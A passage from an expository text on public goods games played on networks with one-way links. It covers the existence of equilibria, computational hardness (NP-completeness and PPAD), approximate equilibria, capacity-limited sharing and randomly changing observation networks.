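Even when an equilibrium exists, players may not find it. Suppose the players in the ring of three take turns under summation, starting when player 3 is giving 0.6. Player 1 gives 0.4, player 2 gives 0.6 and player 3 gives 0.4. In the next round they give 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and these two rounds repeat forever. If all three instead move gradually and at the same time towards their best responses, their contributions approach ½.

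*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) identifies classes of networks on which best responses do converge, including all networks without cycles. One-way links can even make an equilibrium more stable. Consider a star where the centre supplies the leaves but not the reverse. If the centre's contribution slips from 1 to 0.99, it returns to 1 because the leaves' responses cannot affect it. With two-way links, those responses would push it down to zero.

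### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Papadimitriou and Peng prove that deciding whether a best-shot game with one-way links has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. Huang and colleagues trace the equivalent result about kernels to Chvátal in 1973. Like the earlier proof about the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, this one turns a logic puzzle into a network. A simple version has two parts:

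1. For each variable, create two players who supply each other, one for "true" and one for "false". Exactly one of them contributes in equilibrium.
2. For each condition, create a one-way ring of three players. Every statement that would meet the condition supplies the same member of that ring.

If at least one of the statements contributes, the ring member linked to them free-rides, the next contributes and the third free-rides. If none does, the ring's members can rely only on each other, and the ring has no pure equilibrium. The whole network therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of "true" and "false" meets all the conditions. One-way links are essential because they let the variables affect the rings without the rings affecting the variables.

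For an indivisible good whose value depends on the number of contributors, Papadimitriou and Peng classify every function. Only three kinds are easy:

- **Flat:** the first contribution is not worth its cost, so the best-response pattern starts with 0 and it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.
- **Steep:** every further contribution is worth its cost, so everyone contributes.
- **Alternating:** the pattern is 1,0,1,0,…, and a computer can solve the odd-or-even equations as before.

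Even when it is easy to determine whether a function has a pure equilibrium, the function may not have one. In the ring of three, the alternating pattern requires exactly one contributor in each pair of player and supplier. Each player belongs to two pairs, so adding up the contributors in the three pairs counts each contributor twice and must give an even number. One contributor per pair would give a total of 3, so there is no pure equilibrium.

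For every other function, the problem is NP-complete. This includes decreasing patterns such as 1,1,0,0,…, which are easy on two-way networks. The potential function Q that makes them easy there subtracts one for each link between two contributors. This works only if the link gives both of them the same reason to stop contributing, and a one-way link affects only one of them.

### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

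The indivisible game always has a mixed equilibrium, and the summation game with a divisible good always has a pure one, but knowing that an equilibrium exists does not provide a quick way to find it. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, because a path with a known start must also have an end, however long the path is. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in this class, and nobody knows a quick method for any PPAD-complete problem.

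Papadimitriou and Peng's results for one-way links are as follows.

| Rule | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | How hard is it to find an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot, indivisible | Not always, and NP-complete to decide | PPAD-hard, even if mixed |
| Summation, divisible | Always | PPAD-complete |
| Weakest-link | Always | Trivial |

Under the weakest-link rule, everyone giving the stand-alone level is an equilibrium, as in a single group. If everyone has at least one supplier, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium.

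Under summation, an equilibrium is quick to find on two-way networks because a maximal independent set provides one. One-way links can make the problem harder because they allow players' contributions to act as steps in a calculation. A player whose supplier gives x gives 1 − x. A player whose suppliers give 1 − x and y gives x − y, or nothing if this is negative. Longer chains can carry out more complicated calculations and feed the results back to the start, so finding an equilibrium can be as hard as finding a fixed point of a complicated function. With two-way links, each later step would also change the earlier ones.

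### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find. In an approximate equilibrium, players may use any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best available. At c = ½, everyone contributing meets this standard with ε = ½, because each player gets ½ and could get at most 1 by free-riding. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024) prove in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* that guaranteeing any fixed ε below ½ is PPAD-hard. For other costs, the limit is the smaller of c and 1 − c.

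Their proof uses networks in which some players have many suppliers, and the number of suppliers grows as ε approaches the limit. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, show that much better approximations are possible when no player has more than two suppliers.

1. Players without suppliers contribute.
2. Anyone with a contributing supplier free-rides, and anyone whose suppliers all free-ride contributes. Repeat until this settles nobody else.
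3. Everyone still undecided contributes with the same probability.

An undecided player has one or two undecided suppliers and no contributing ones. If each undecided player stays out with probability a, the chance that no supplier contributes is a with one supplier and a² with two. In an exact equilibrium this chance would equal c. At c = ½, setting a to 0.618 makes the two chances 0.618 and 0.382. Both are about 0.12 away from ½, so ε is about 0.12. If nobody has more than one supplier, setting a equal to c gives an exact equilibrium, as in the ring of three.

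The method also works for summation with a divisible good. If every undecided player gives 0.4, the best response is 0.6 for a player with one undecided supplier and 0.2 for a player with two, so nobody is more than 0.2 from their best response. If every undecided player gives 1/3 instead, nobody is more than 1/3 from their best response, however many suppliers they have.

### Networks close to trees

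Restricting the shape of the network also makes the problem easier. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, a connected network without loops. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and a group of n players who are all linked to each other has n − 1.

Papadimitriou and Peng show that quick search methods exist when the network's treewidth is suitably bounded. A few players then separate the network into parts, so a program can try each combination of their choices and solve the parts one at a time. A pure equilibrium may still not exist. For example, the one-way ring of three players has a treewidth of only 2 but no pure equilibrium under best-shot.

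### When contributors can serve only a few people

In the models so far, each contributor serves everyone they can reach. Deligkas and colleagues instead study an indivisible best-shot good that each contributor can share with at most k others, such as a car with k free seats. Contributors choose whom to serve, and the choice does not affect their own payoff.

The limit can create a pure equilibrium. If the ring of three gains a fourth person who benefits from player 3 and supplies nobody, there is still no pure equilibrium without a limit. With k = 1, player 3 can serve the fourth person instead of player 1. Player 1 then contributes and serves player 2, who free-rides. Since player 2 contributes nothing, player 3 has a reason to keep contributing.

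Limiting how many players a contributor can supply can also remove a pure equilibrium. Suppose an outsider supplies one member of each of two separate rings of three. Without a limit, the outsider's contribution lets both rings reach a pure equilibrium. With k = 1, the outsider can supply only one ring, and the other has no pure equilibrium.

With two-way links, a pure equilibrium exists whatever the limit. With one-way links and k = 1, Deligkas and colleagues prove that one still exists if the network has no cycles, or if the players divide into two sides with links only between them. In general, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists with one-way links is NP-complete for every k. The problem becomes easy for k = 1 if every player can reach every other by following the links, because a pure equilibrium then exists exactly when some even-sized group of players is also connected in this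 way. For k of 2 or more, the problem remains NP-complete even on these networks.

Mixed equilibria are also easier to find when k = 1. One can choose a recipient for each player in advance, then fix the actions of the players whom nobody would serve and of their recipients. Repeating the second step leaves only separate rings, where everyone contributes with probability 1 − c. For k of 2 or more, the problem is PPAD-hard, because nobody supplies more than two others in the networks used in Do Dinh and Hollender's hardness proof.

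Limited sharing can also waste contributions. Suppose 100 people are all linked and each contributor can serve three others. Twenty-five contributors could serve everyone, but there is an equilibrium in which 97 people contribute and all choose the same three free-riders. More generally, if each contributor can serve k others, the worst equilibrium in a large group can have almost k + 1 times as many contributors as necessary. When k = 1, the best pure equilibrium, if one exists, has no more contributors than necessary, but for larger k, even the best one has close to k times as many on some networks.

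### When the links keep changing

People may not know a fixed network well enough to play an equilibrium on it. *Influence networks and public goods* (López-Pintado, 2016) studies a large population where each person observes new people at random in each period. People occasionally reconsider their choice, and when they do, they contribute only if nobody they currently observe is contributing.

Suppose everyone observes d others, and let θ be the share of people who contribute. The chance that none of the d is contributing is (1 − θ)^d, so the share stays constant when

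θ = (1 − θ)^d

The left side rises with θ and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. The share of people who contribute is 50% for d = 1, 38% for d = 2 and 32% for d = 3. The population approaches this share from any starting point, although individuals keep switching between contributing and not contributing. At d = 1, half of the people contribute, a quarter free-ride and a quarter go without the good.

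If people observe different numbers of others, it also matters who observes whom. *Public goods in directed networks* (López-Pintado, 2013) related contributions to the distribution of these numbers, and the later model lets people who observe many others be more visible too. Suppose half of the population observes one person and half observes three. If everyone is equally visible, 40% contribute. If those who observe three people are three times as visible, 45% contribute, but the chance that a given link leads to a contributor falls from 40% to 36%, because people who observe only one other person contribute most often and fewer people now see them.
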